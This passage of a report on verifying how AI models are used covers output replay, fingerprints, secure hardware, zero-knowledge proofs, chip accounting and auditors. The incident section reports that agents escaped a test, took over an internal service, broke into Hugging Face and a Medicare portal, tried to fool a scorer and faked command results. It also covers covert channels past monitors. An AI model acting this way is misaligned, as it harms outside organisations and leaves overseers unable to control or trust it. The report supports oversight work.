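The calculation assumes that a challenge will expose the cheat, which depends on most of the verifiers being honest. Somebody also has to make the challenge. A hospital that received a worse model than it paid for would have a reason to, but one that had secretly asked for an unapproved model would not, and its patients wouldn't know there was anything to challenge.

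### Comparing the model's internal numbers

Tokens give limited evidence of which model produced an output, because two different models often produce the same token. Even then, the models' internal calculations differ. As a model processes a token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, often with more than 4,000 numbers in each list. A provider could send these to the verifier, but they would take up far more space than the answer.

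Karvonen and colleagues also propose compressing activations into a fingerprint. The provider and the verifier generate the same random table of numbers, *P*, from a shared seed. The provider multiplies its activations *a* by this table to get a short fingerprint *f* = *Pa*, perhaps eight numbers long, and sends it with the answer. The verifier reruns the text, computes its own fingerprint, and measures the distance between the two. This works because such random compression roughly preserves distances, so activations that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart too.

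These fingerprints detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, so they suit short answers such as bookings much better than the token test does. They also don't require the provider and verifier to use the same seed for choosing words. But the verifier still needs the weights, and the provider has to change its software to record the fingerprints.

Fingerprints also have a weakness that replaying tokens doesn't. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a fingerprint shows that the model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could have another model, or a person, write "urgent", then run the finished booking through M and send genuine fingerprints. Since processing a finished text is several times faster than generating it, this could save the provider money. Karvonen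 and colleagues recommend combining fingerprints with a replay of the tokens to close this gap.

*VeriLLM* applies similar checks to networks in which strangers rent out their computers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), many of whom work for a company called Gradient, had to deal with verifiers who save effort by approving answers without checking them. Their system requires verifiers to submit randomly selected pieces of their own calculations. The same computers answer requests and verify them, and can't distinguish between the two tasks. If somebody disputes the result, a new group of verifiers checks it. The system relies on a majority of the whole network being honest.

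Wang and colleagues say that verifying an answer takes about 1% of the computing resources needed to produce it, but this depends heavily on the task. Their formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and answer, so if the prompt were forty letters and the answer a short list, verification would take almost as many resources as the original processing. For long answers, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that processing finished text is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it, which suggests that verification takes at least 10% of the original resources.

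### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation lets someone without the weights check which model ran. Some chips can run software in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that is supposed to keep out even the machine's owner. Using these areas to protect data while it is being processed is called confidential computing.

When the software starts, the chip calculates a hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the software. The chip signs the hash with a secret key from its manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved software's hash. The hash has to cover the model's weights as well as the program that runs them, or the operator could load a different model into the approved program.

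A regulator could do this without seeing the weights or the patients' letters, and each answer could come with a signed statement that M produced it. The reduction in performance is modest. In measurements Song cites, secure mode reduced the amount of work an H100 chip could do by 2.9% when it handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one.

However, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. The signature proves little if someone steals the manufacturer's keys or finds a flaw that lets the operator change the software after the chip has measured it. Wang and colleagues also warn of side-channel attacks, in which someone learns secrets from indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes. A hospital may trust a chip company, but a state may not trust its rival's chips, which is one reason security features in chips are a contested part of proposals for AI treaties.

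### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can in principle remove the need to trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data used in it. For a language model, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to particular weights without disclosing them. The provider can't later switch to other weights without breaking the cryptography.

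The provider then turns the calculation behind an answer into a very large set of equations. It commits to all the intermediate values and responds to randomly chosen checks of whether the equations hold. Random masks hide the values. A provider that had used other weights would almost certainly fail some of the checks. The verifier needs only the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof, so this can work for a closed model.

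The main obstacle is the time it takes to compute a proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days, and preparing the commitments would take another 23 days. Newer systems are much faster. According to Song, proving the output of a model with 400 billion parameters with FlashProve took about 72 times as long as the model takes to process a prompt.

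Most of these systems prove the output of a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, because they suit the mathematics better. The real model's rounding can lead it to choose a different token, and then an honest provider can't prove the answer it gave.

A proof also doesn't show whether the committed weights are any good. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to a large model whose weights are mostly zeros or otherwise trivial. The proof is valid even though the model does little useful computation. Somebody therefore has to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model that auditors tested. Otherwise the hospital's regulator learns only that the provider used the same unknown model each time.

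### FlashProve-Next

Song's FlashProve-Next, dated November 2026, claims to solve several of these problems for closed models. The model runs almost normally, with its usual rounding, while the software records intermediate values. After the model answers, a separate program proves that a random sample of the calculations was correct to within the rounding errors expected from the real hardware. The proof also covers hidden instructions and reasoning without revealing them. Anyone with an ordinary computer can check the proof.

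Random sampling saves work but leaves room for small violations. At the standard setting, a provider could get almost half of the computation wrong, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass. A larger violation would be very hard to hide, because if half of the calculations are wrong, the chance that 105 random samples miss them all is one in 2¹⁰⁵. Song uses so many samples because a dishonest provider could keep generating proofs until the samples missed the errors. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would require 2,073 samples in total instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work.

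Even under the stricter setting, the proof might still pass if the provider changed only "routine" to "urgent" in a long answer. Song says the system doesn't protect against such small changes. Changing one word saves no money, and the system is designed to catch a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model.

Long prompts leave another gap because the model spends much of its computation relating each word to all the earlier ones, and many of these relationships hardly affect the answer. Song estimates that with a prompt of about 32,000 tokens, a provider that knew exactly which relationships to ignore could skip 52–55% of the computation without exceeding the permitted rounding error. Recording one more type of value would reduce the share it could skip to 33–37%.

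The most complete recent test used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Answering took 5.54 seconds, and proving the answer took about 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long. Checking the proof took about 11 seconds. This version used 153 samples and requires an outsider to supply a random number after the provider has committed to its records. Song suggests proving about 1% of answers, chosen at random after the model has given them. This would still roughly double the computing the service needs.

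In a separate test with only 12 samples, the system accepted an honest answer and rejected 13 kinds of cheating, including quantization, skipped layers and altered hidden instructions. Song also tested a 4-billion-parameter model, but with only six samples, far too few to provide the promised security. For a 30-billion-parameter model, Song proved only one component, with the weights visible. The claim about closed production models therefore rests on the design and on tests with small open-weight models.

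The security claims assume that standard cryptographic tools work as expected, and some of the mathematics for the faster version is unfinished. Song verified much of the theory with proof-checking software, but did not verify that the program matches the theory. An honest provider can pass only if its rounding errors stay within declared limits. Song found that a common default setting pushed errors past those limits in 75% of the results checked for two types of operation. Changing the setting and one other part of the calculation slowed the model by 1–3%.

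All the measurements come from Song, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, who has published the code and raw results so that others can try to reproduce them. A small mistake in a system this complicated could let a false proof through, so the system needs outside review before a regulator relies on it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose a hospital promised to use M only for booking appointments, but used it to rank the forty patients. The provider proves that the approved version of M produced the ranking, and the proof is as valid as it would be for a permitted booking. A regulator would have to read the request to notice that the hospital had broken its promise.

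The proof can help after something has gone wrong. For example, if a patient sues over a late appointment, it could stop the provider from blaming another model. But the proof helps only if somebody knows that the answer exists. The hospital could submit valid proofs for 400 bookings while ranking its patients on another machine that produces no proofs. To find that machine, a verifier would have to account for the hospital's computers as well as its answers.

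## Ruling out undeclared use by accounting for chips and data centres

The largest AI projects need thousands of specialised chips and cost billions of dollars, which makes them harder to hide than a server in a hospital basement. A verifier can therefore try to count the chips and find out what each was doing. Most research on this approach concerns agreements between rival states, which may suspect each other of using AI in secret.

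Suppose two states agree not to deploy a powerful model widely until it has passed certain safety tests. One of them declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips and lists the work those chips did last month. The other wants to know whether the list is accurate, and whether the first state also ran an untested model that it didn't list.

### Four things to check

The four checks from Baker and colleagues apply to the state as they did to the hospital. The rival can replay a sample of the declared computations to confirm that the list is accurate. It then has to test whether the declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires.

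To confirm that the list is complete, the rival has to account for everything that happened in the data centres it knows about and make sure there are no others.

The state could also split a violation between declared and hidden data centres. If the agreement covers projects that use more than 2,000 chips, the state could run an untested model on 1,500 chips in a declared data centre and another 1,500 in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest making each check stricter than the agreement. In this example, the rival would look for any undeclared project above 1,000 chips in either place.

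The reason for counting chips is that the other ingredients of AI are harder to track. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little space.

To carry out the checks, they propose six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could complete all four checks if it worked well, so a rival that used several layers would have a backup if one failed. Three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies. The three technical layers use features built into the chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure things like power.

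### Records kept by the chips

The most detailed evidence would come from the chips. Some have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, stating which code, model and data produced the result. The rival would compare the certificates with the state's list, and a certificate with no matching entry would reveal an undeclared use.

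This requires more than attestation for a single answer. The chip must be unable to run without producing a certificate, and the operator must not be able to delete any. Numbering the certificates with a counter in the chip that can only go up would help, because a deleted certificate would leave a gap.

Chips could also help prevent the use of hidden data centres. If a chip slowed down whenever it went too long without a new licence from the verifier, an undeclared data centre would soon be useless. But this would let one state turn off another's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, or letting the verifier see licence requests but not refuse them.

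Parts of this layer already exist. Several leading chips offer confidential computing, and developers have published a limited version of the signed certificates. But software still can't reliably recognise a model's weights if the operator has disguised them. Verifiers also need a practical way to check that a finished chip matches its published design, in case the manufacturer is helping the state to cheat.

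Existing chips are probably not secure enough to withstand attacks by a determined state. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technology for confidential computing and related protections. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a chip they have already sold, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

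### Taps on the network

The second technical layer uses separate devices that copy some of the data the chips send to one another. A rival that doesn't trust the state's chips may still trust these devices if both sides have inspected them.

The most informative place for a tap is between individual chips, but the connections there carry about a terabyte a second and have proprietary designs, so manufacturers would have to modify or replace them. Tapping the cables between servers is easier because they carry closer to 100 gigabytes a second, but those taps would miss any work that stayed inside one server. At these speeds, a tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so it would have to keep a random sample or analyse the data immediately.

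The verifier would compare the sample with the declaration by working out what the data should look like if the chips had run the declared program. It could also try to reconstruct the program from the data. Baker and colleagues call this matching "an unsolved problem". Encryption makes the matching harder, unless the state provides its keys for use in a secure facility.

Taps might also be able to find an undeclared model in the chips' memory. The tap would send the data centre enough random data to fill the chips' memory, then check whether it can send all the data back. If a hidden model were taking up a third of the memory, the chips wouldn't have room for all the random data. But passing this test gives no evidence of what the chips were doing an hour earlier.

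### Power and heat

Sensors in the third technical layer measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. In a method called compute accounting, the rival uses these readings to estimate how much computing the data centre did in total, then subtracts the declared work it has confirmed to see how much is left. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the same aim from the operator's side, which is to show that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) remain for a violation.

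No meter shows how many calculations a chip has performed. Chips rarely run at their maximum speed, partly because they spend time waiting for data. Their utilisation, the share of that maximum that goes into useful work, ranges from below 1% to around 90%. Baker and colleagues consider three ways around this problem.

The simplest is to assume that the operator works efficiently and calculate how long the declared work should have taken:

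chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

Suppose a chip can do at most 100 units of work an hour, and the state declares 40 units for every chip-hour. If 40% is the best utilisation anyone can achieve, the declared work accounts for all the time. But if the state has secretly found a way to reach 50%, it can finish that work in 80% of the time and use the other 20% for undeclared work. The rival could guard against this by assuming 50%, but then an honest state that achieves only 40% could not account for a fifth of its chip-hours.

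A second approach estimates how many operations the chips performed by multiplying the electricity they used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. This ratio depends on the type of work, the temperature and how worn the chip is. A third approach compares the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* made a small early attempt at this kind of comparison.

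The state could also exaggerate how much declared work it did. It could claim to have run a job ten times when it ran it once, or submit a program full of calculations that its chips never performed. A verifier can search for duplicate jobs, but Baker and colleagues expect the padded programs to be harder to detect.

Sensors are less intrusive than taps, and a data centre can add them without replacing its chips. But suitable sensors may not exist yet, and accurate accounting might require one for every chip. The verifier would also need server cases that reveal or prevent tampering, and better models of how much power each type of work should use.

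### What a 3% error can hide

Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours (10,000 × 24 × 30). Suppose the rival can account for these to within 3%, which is optimistic given how much utilisation varies. The state can then use 216,000 chip-hours for something else, equivalent to 300 chips running all month, and stay within that margin of error.

That may be good enough for a rule about training. A project that uses 2,000 chips for 90 days needs about 4.3 million chip-hours, so at 216,000 chip-hours a month, the state would need 20 months to complete it in secret. By then, somebody might have revealed the project, and the model might be out of date.

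Running a finished model takes much less computing than training one. If each chip generates 1,000 tokens a second, 216,000 chip-hours yield about 780 billion tokens. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes 2,000 tokens a second for chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which would double the total. The surveillance platform in Mali that Anthropic reported covers about 25 million SIM cards. The 780 billion tokens would be enough to write a 1,000-token report on every SIM card, every day for a month, ignoring the time the model needs to read its input.

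Adding sensors would reduce only some of the error. If the 3% came from random inaccuracies in each chip's sensor, these would mostly cancel out across 10,000 chips, leaving an error of about 0.03% (3% ÷ √10,000). But if the rival has assumed the wrong utilisation, every chip's estimate is off in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out.

Even an error of 0.03% would hide nearly 8 billion tokens. A hospital that used a million tokens a day would need about eight chip-hours a month, roughly a millionth of the data centre's total. Compute accounting could therefore be accurate enough to catch a secret training run and still miss a great deal of secret use. Baker and colleagues think chip records and network taps might do better, because they could show what each chip ran. These methods might also ensure that a model's weights stay encrypted everywhere except on monitored chips.

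Some methods for policing training would, by design, still allow undeclared use. Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between groups of chips is promising. A group of 128 chips, for example, would have fast links within the group but very slow links to the outside. Training a large model across many groups would require them to exchange huge amounts of data about how to adjust its weights, which the slow links would prevent. But answers to users are short enough to get through easily. An inspector could check the limit without seeing any code, but the state could still use the chips to run any model it liked.

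### Chips in undeclared places

This accounting doesn't help if the state has a second data centre its rival doesn't know about. Satellite pictures may reveal some hidden sites, but a state could build underground or underwater, or disguise the data centre as another kind of facility. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips more than searching for buildings. The chip supply chain is narrow, which makes it easier to monitor. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a state might not need a single large data centre.

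In the low-tech version, inspectors count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure nobody takes them away. States could start doing this immediately. In the high-tech version, servers in known locations time a chip's replies to establish where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second can't be more than about 150 kilometres from the server. But if the state extracts the chip's secret key, another device can reply in its place.

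Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Chips already in circulation are a problem for this plan. They cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If verifiers lost track of 1% of these, about 40,000 chips would be unaccounted for, enough for four data centres like the one in the example.

Efforts to avoid one check can make another more effective. For example, a state that built a data centre underwater to hide it might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such projects, and the company's staff could report it.

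### Fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves

A verifier could check what comes out of the data centre instead of measuring what the chips do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, which appeared at ICML 2026, describes a device that would sit on every connection between a group of chips and the outside world. It would hash all the data passing through and send the hashes to the rival, while the state kept the data.

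The rival would later choose some of the hashes at random. For each one, the state would have to produce the original data in a secure facility and replay the computation that generated it. By checking 3,200 hashes, the rival would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, even if only one in 1,000 were false.

A state might try to hide messages in traffic that looks innocent, for example by sending packets of data slightly earlier or later as a code, or by putting information in parts of the packets that normally don't matter. To prevent this, the device would release packets on a fixed schedule and overwrite those parts with random numbers. Both sides would help generate the numbers, so neither could use them to send a message.

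The two states wouldn't have to trust the same processor either. Passive splitters in the optical cables would give each side a copy of the light signal, so each could check what the other's equipment had sent.

So far, this is a design with cost estimates and a software simulation, and nobody has shown that the full device works. Under worst-case assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Engineers have built similar filters that work at that speed.

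The method also doesn't detect hidden computing directly. It tries to stop the results from leaving, but some could still get out. Replays have to tolerate small rounding differences, so a state could hide about 0.1 bits of information in its choice of each token. In the worst case, it could smuggle 40 megabits a second out of a data centre with 200,000 chips, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact replays could prevent most of this leakage.

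A smaller gap would remain because the state could fake a hardware failure to cut off an answer at a chosen word. At normal failure rates, this could carry about 1,000 bits a day, far too little for a model's weights. But a ranking of forty patients takes only 160 bits, so fake failures could carry six such rankings a day. The answer to a yes-or-no question about a suspect takes one bit. Fingerprinting therefore protects much better against the theft of a model than against secret decisions with very short answers.

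The rival would also have to monitor the site physically. Otherwise, the state could send results by radio or through the power lines, or have somebody read them inside the building and then leave.

### The conflict between inspection and secrecy

To do any of these checks, the rival needs access to a data centre that may contain some of the state's most valuable secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an arms inspection thorough enough to catch a cheat may also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit, so even a state that intends to comply may refuse it. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

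The problem is severe for AI because an inspector may need to examine what the state wants to protect, such as a model's weights or requests that contain military plans.

Even hashes can reveal secrets if each one covers too little text. If each hash covers a single token and a model has 200,000 possible tokens, the rival can hash all 200,000 in advance and look up each token of the output. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* therefore suggests putting at least ten tokens in each piece of output, or calculating each hash over many pieces, so that there are too many possibilities to try.

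Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both states would help to build and guard. The state being inspected would send its encrypted records there, and software would check them against the earlier hashes. The software would then run the rival's tests and release only the results, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". The rival could therefore test the model without seeing it or revealing the test questions.

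Baker and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which the rival supplies the computers, so it knows that nobody has tampered with the test. The state controls all communication out of the room to make sure that nobody copies its model.

If a test result is unclear, a human inspector could ask further questions, but every answer would reveal a little more to the inspector. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this instead, since the operators could erase the auditors' memories afterwards. Baker and colleagues don't know when AI auditors will be reliable enough.

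Confidential checking can also conflict with the privacy of ordinary users. The verifier can replay only requests that the state or its companies have kept, but a hospital with a zero-retention agreement, for example, has paid for a service that doesn't keep its requests.

Armed forces would have further reasons to refuse visits, which could reveal where a data centre is and what is near it. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive equipment such as advanced weapons. They also suggest research into data centres in containers, which verifiers might be able to monitor even after the owner moved them to a secret location.

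### How soon this could work

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. Harack and colleagues were more cautious in July 2025, rating rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable at the time but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues thought methods based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they expected that states could probably get around the technical layers until there was much more research and testing.

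These conclusions differ less than they seem to, because Scher and Thiergart also found that most of their methods needed years of research. They were more optimistic about the near future because inspectors with physical access could often make up for the missing technology. Harack and colleagues assumed that states would use AI for secret military and intelligence work, and that an agreement might have to cover even this. Inspectors are a less convincing substitute for technology at sites where such work is done. Harack and colleagues expected verification of detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of work.

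The agreement between the three reports is also weaker evidence because some of the same people worked on them. Aaron Scher and Baker's co-author Miles Brundage both contributed to the Oxford Martin report. All three rely mainly on reasoning and expert opinion, since nobody has tested a complete system against a state that was trying to cheat.

Their optimism applies mostly to large-scale computing. Scher and Thiergart's main example is a large training run, and Baker and colleagues leave out smaller projects. Harack and colleagues include smaller data centres, because a state might combine several to train one model. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring all use of a finished model would be difficult, since the verifier would have to know about every copy. They suggest keeping the weights inside a few closely watched data centres, which is possible only if nobody has already released or stolen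 the weights.

Verification may get harder with time, even for large projects, because a state will need less hardware to build or run a model of a given ability as chips and algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to give societies time to prepare defences. They don't expect it to permanently stop any particular capability from spreading.

Engineers have started to build parts of these systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, the replay method, on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing has equipped racks of H100 servers for testing verification methods. A government-funded red team controls the test plan there and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading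 figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

Amodo's account describes both projects but gives no results, and the company has an interest in the field's success. The account also lists several claims that such systems might eventually prove, for example that a group of chips is only running models, not training them, or that the model in use has passed certain tests. A state could prove both claims and still use the approved model to spy on its citizens.

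## Auditors, inspectors and insiders

A regulator who suspects that the hospital let model M ration its appointments could ask the clerk who pasted in the forty letters. She may know who wanted the ranking and what happened to it. A doctor may remember whether he changed the order, and a manager may have emailed staff telling them to follow the list. None of this is in the provider's logs, and a chip's certificates or a network tap wouldn't show it either.

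An inspector can look for evidence of purpose in emails, minutes and people's memories. She can question the clerk and the doctor separately and compare their accounts with the calendar. If the appointments match M's ranking exactly and the doctor can't explain why one patient waited six weeks, it is hard to believe that he made the decisions.

Witnesses have their own weaknesses. A clerk may forget, lie to protect a colleague, or say little with her manager in the room. She also knows only her own part of the work. If AI systems take over more of the work, inspectors will have fewer people to ask.

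To do the job well, an inspector must be able to choose which records she sees and publish what she finds. Her income shouldn't depend on the hospital's goodwill, and the clerk needs legal protection from being sacked for talking to her. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI developers for similar terms. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. AI companies could not own them or do other significant business with them.

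### An attack that its developer did not notice

An inspector who questions a company usually assumes that the company knows what its own systems have done. In July 2026, OpenAI did not. It was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using software tools. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI later published these dates:

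| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving each other notes on an internal service. |
| 26 May | By now, some agents have reached the internet without permission. Around this time, a team at OpenAI notices some of the activity. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that there is no need to stop the test. |
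| 5 July | After the internal service breaks down, staff discover that agents had taken control of it. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents. |
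| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking them to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

OpenAI did not connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents until a week after the attack ended, and by then Hugging Face had already gone public. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

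In May, one team saw agents exchanging messages, and the staff who handled the June alert saw it too. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise in early July what the messages meant. An outsider who interviewed the right team in June might have learned more than from even an honest formal statement by the company.

### The Medicare portal

The other incident took OpenAI much longer to discover. On 19 June, an agent that was supposed to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency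 responsible for the portal, at a public address for security tips.

The agency's staff saw the email the next day. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public later that month.

OpenAI thus took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach and at least another 29 to notify the agency. (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date.) OpenAI attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six reports, none of them on the Medicare breach. The framework has a slower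 track for cases that affect other organizations, according to Tom's Hardware.

The harm appears to have been small. The agent read aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But Services Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI had kept records of its agents' runs, searched them, and decided to send an email.

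In both cases, OpenAI was the developer, provider and deployer, and no outside party had misused its models. The incidents still matter for verifying use, because a declaration of use normally describes what people asked a system to do rather than what it did. OpenAI could truthfully have declared a hacking test and some research on medical spending without mentioning Hugging Face or a break-in at a government portal.

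### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days they spent at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another non-profit. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

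They received a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They had to request data from OpenAI and could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves. They could not test the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

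Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's report describes an attempt to steal the solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This kind of purpose can't be determined with a power meter. The investigators had an advantage because the agents had written down their reasons, which a hospital manager probably wouldn't do.

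The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy, though. In about 7% of them, agents had faked the result of at least one of their own commands as an experiment. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes, but couldn't rule out that they had missed more convincing ones.

Most transcripts were also far too long to read. The investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often described the agents' behaviour too charitably. Wijk and colleagues write that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them. They doubt that anyone could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help.

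The investigators checked whether the evidence was complete. For their first two visits, OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, it supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that they had transcripts from the agents that wrote well over 95% of the messages, although gaps in the transcripts left them able to see only a little over 90% of the activity.

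### How independent was it?

METR took no payment for the investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI had agreed to seven questions, which did not include whether its safeguards worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether its response was adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

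On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to these terms. One wrote that no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes. Another complained that the team was too small and the questions too narrow.

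The investigators acknowledge some of this pressure. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. The objection to the terms is fair, but OpenAI's control was not complete, since the investigators contradicted its account of the motive and published a long list of what they hadn't been able to check.

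According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers.

### How many records to read

An auditor who can't read every record can read a random sample, just as a verifier can replay a sample of a provider's answers. If a share *f* of the hospital's records contain a violation, the chance that *n* random records are all clean is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, this has to be no more than 5%, so the number of records she has to read is

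*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*).

An auditor who checks records at random needs 299 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation if 1% of the records contain one, and about 30,000 if only 0.01% do. The number she needs is roughly three divided by the share of records that contain a violation.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every violation she reads. If she would notice only half of them, she has to read 598 records instead of 299. The formula also assumes that the sample is small compared with the full set of records. If the hospital has 10,000 records and only one is a violation, she has to read 9,500 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

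If an auditor traces 100 randomly chosen messages and finds a transcript for every one, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of all the messages lack one.

This holds only if the records are complete. If the hospital's staff send every forbidden request through an unlogged account, the auditor won't find any of those requests in the records, whether she reads 299 or 30,000. She also has to draw the sample herself, since a dishonest hospital would choose clean records.

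She needs other evidence to find the missing account. She can look for payments to AI companies that don't appear on the hospital's list, or ask receptionists what they do when the booking system is down. The auditors of the US tax agency found undeclared AI tools in much the same way.

### What tests of a model can't establish

Auditors at an AI developer also have to check claims that no record could settle, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that testing a model's behaviour can't support such claims. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model that hides its objective during every test produces the same results as a model with no hidden objective.

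Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents with the access that outside evaluators normally get. Evaluators did not have enough access to check every claim in any of the seven documents they studied most closely. The ratings depend partly on judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text.

Their argument is narrower than their title suggests. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for claims about bias, or about whether a model can do a particular task. For hidden objectives and deception, they also want evidence from inside the model. Such evidence can come from a probe, a simple program that looks for signs of deception in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In a study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.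 But outside evaluators rarely have access to the activations a probe needs.

Seth and Sankarapu answer the objection that aviation regulators also rely on tests, which give probabilities instead of proof. They reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how AI models fail.

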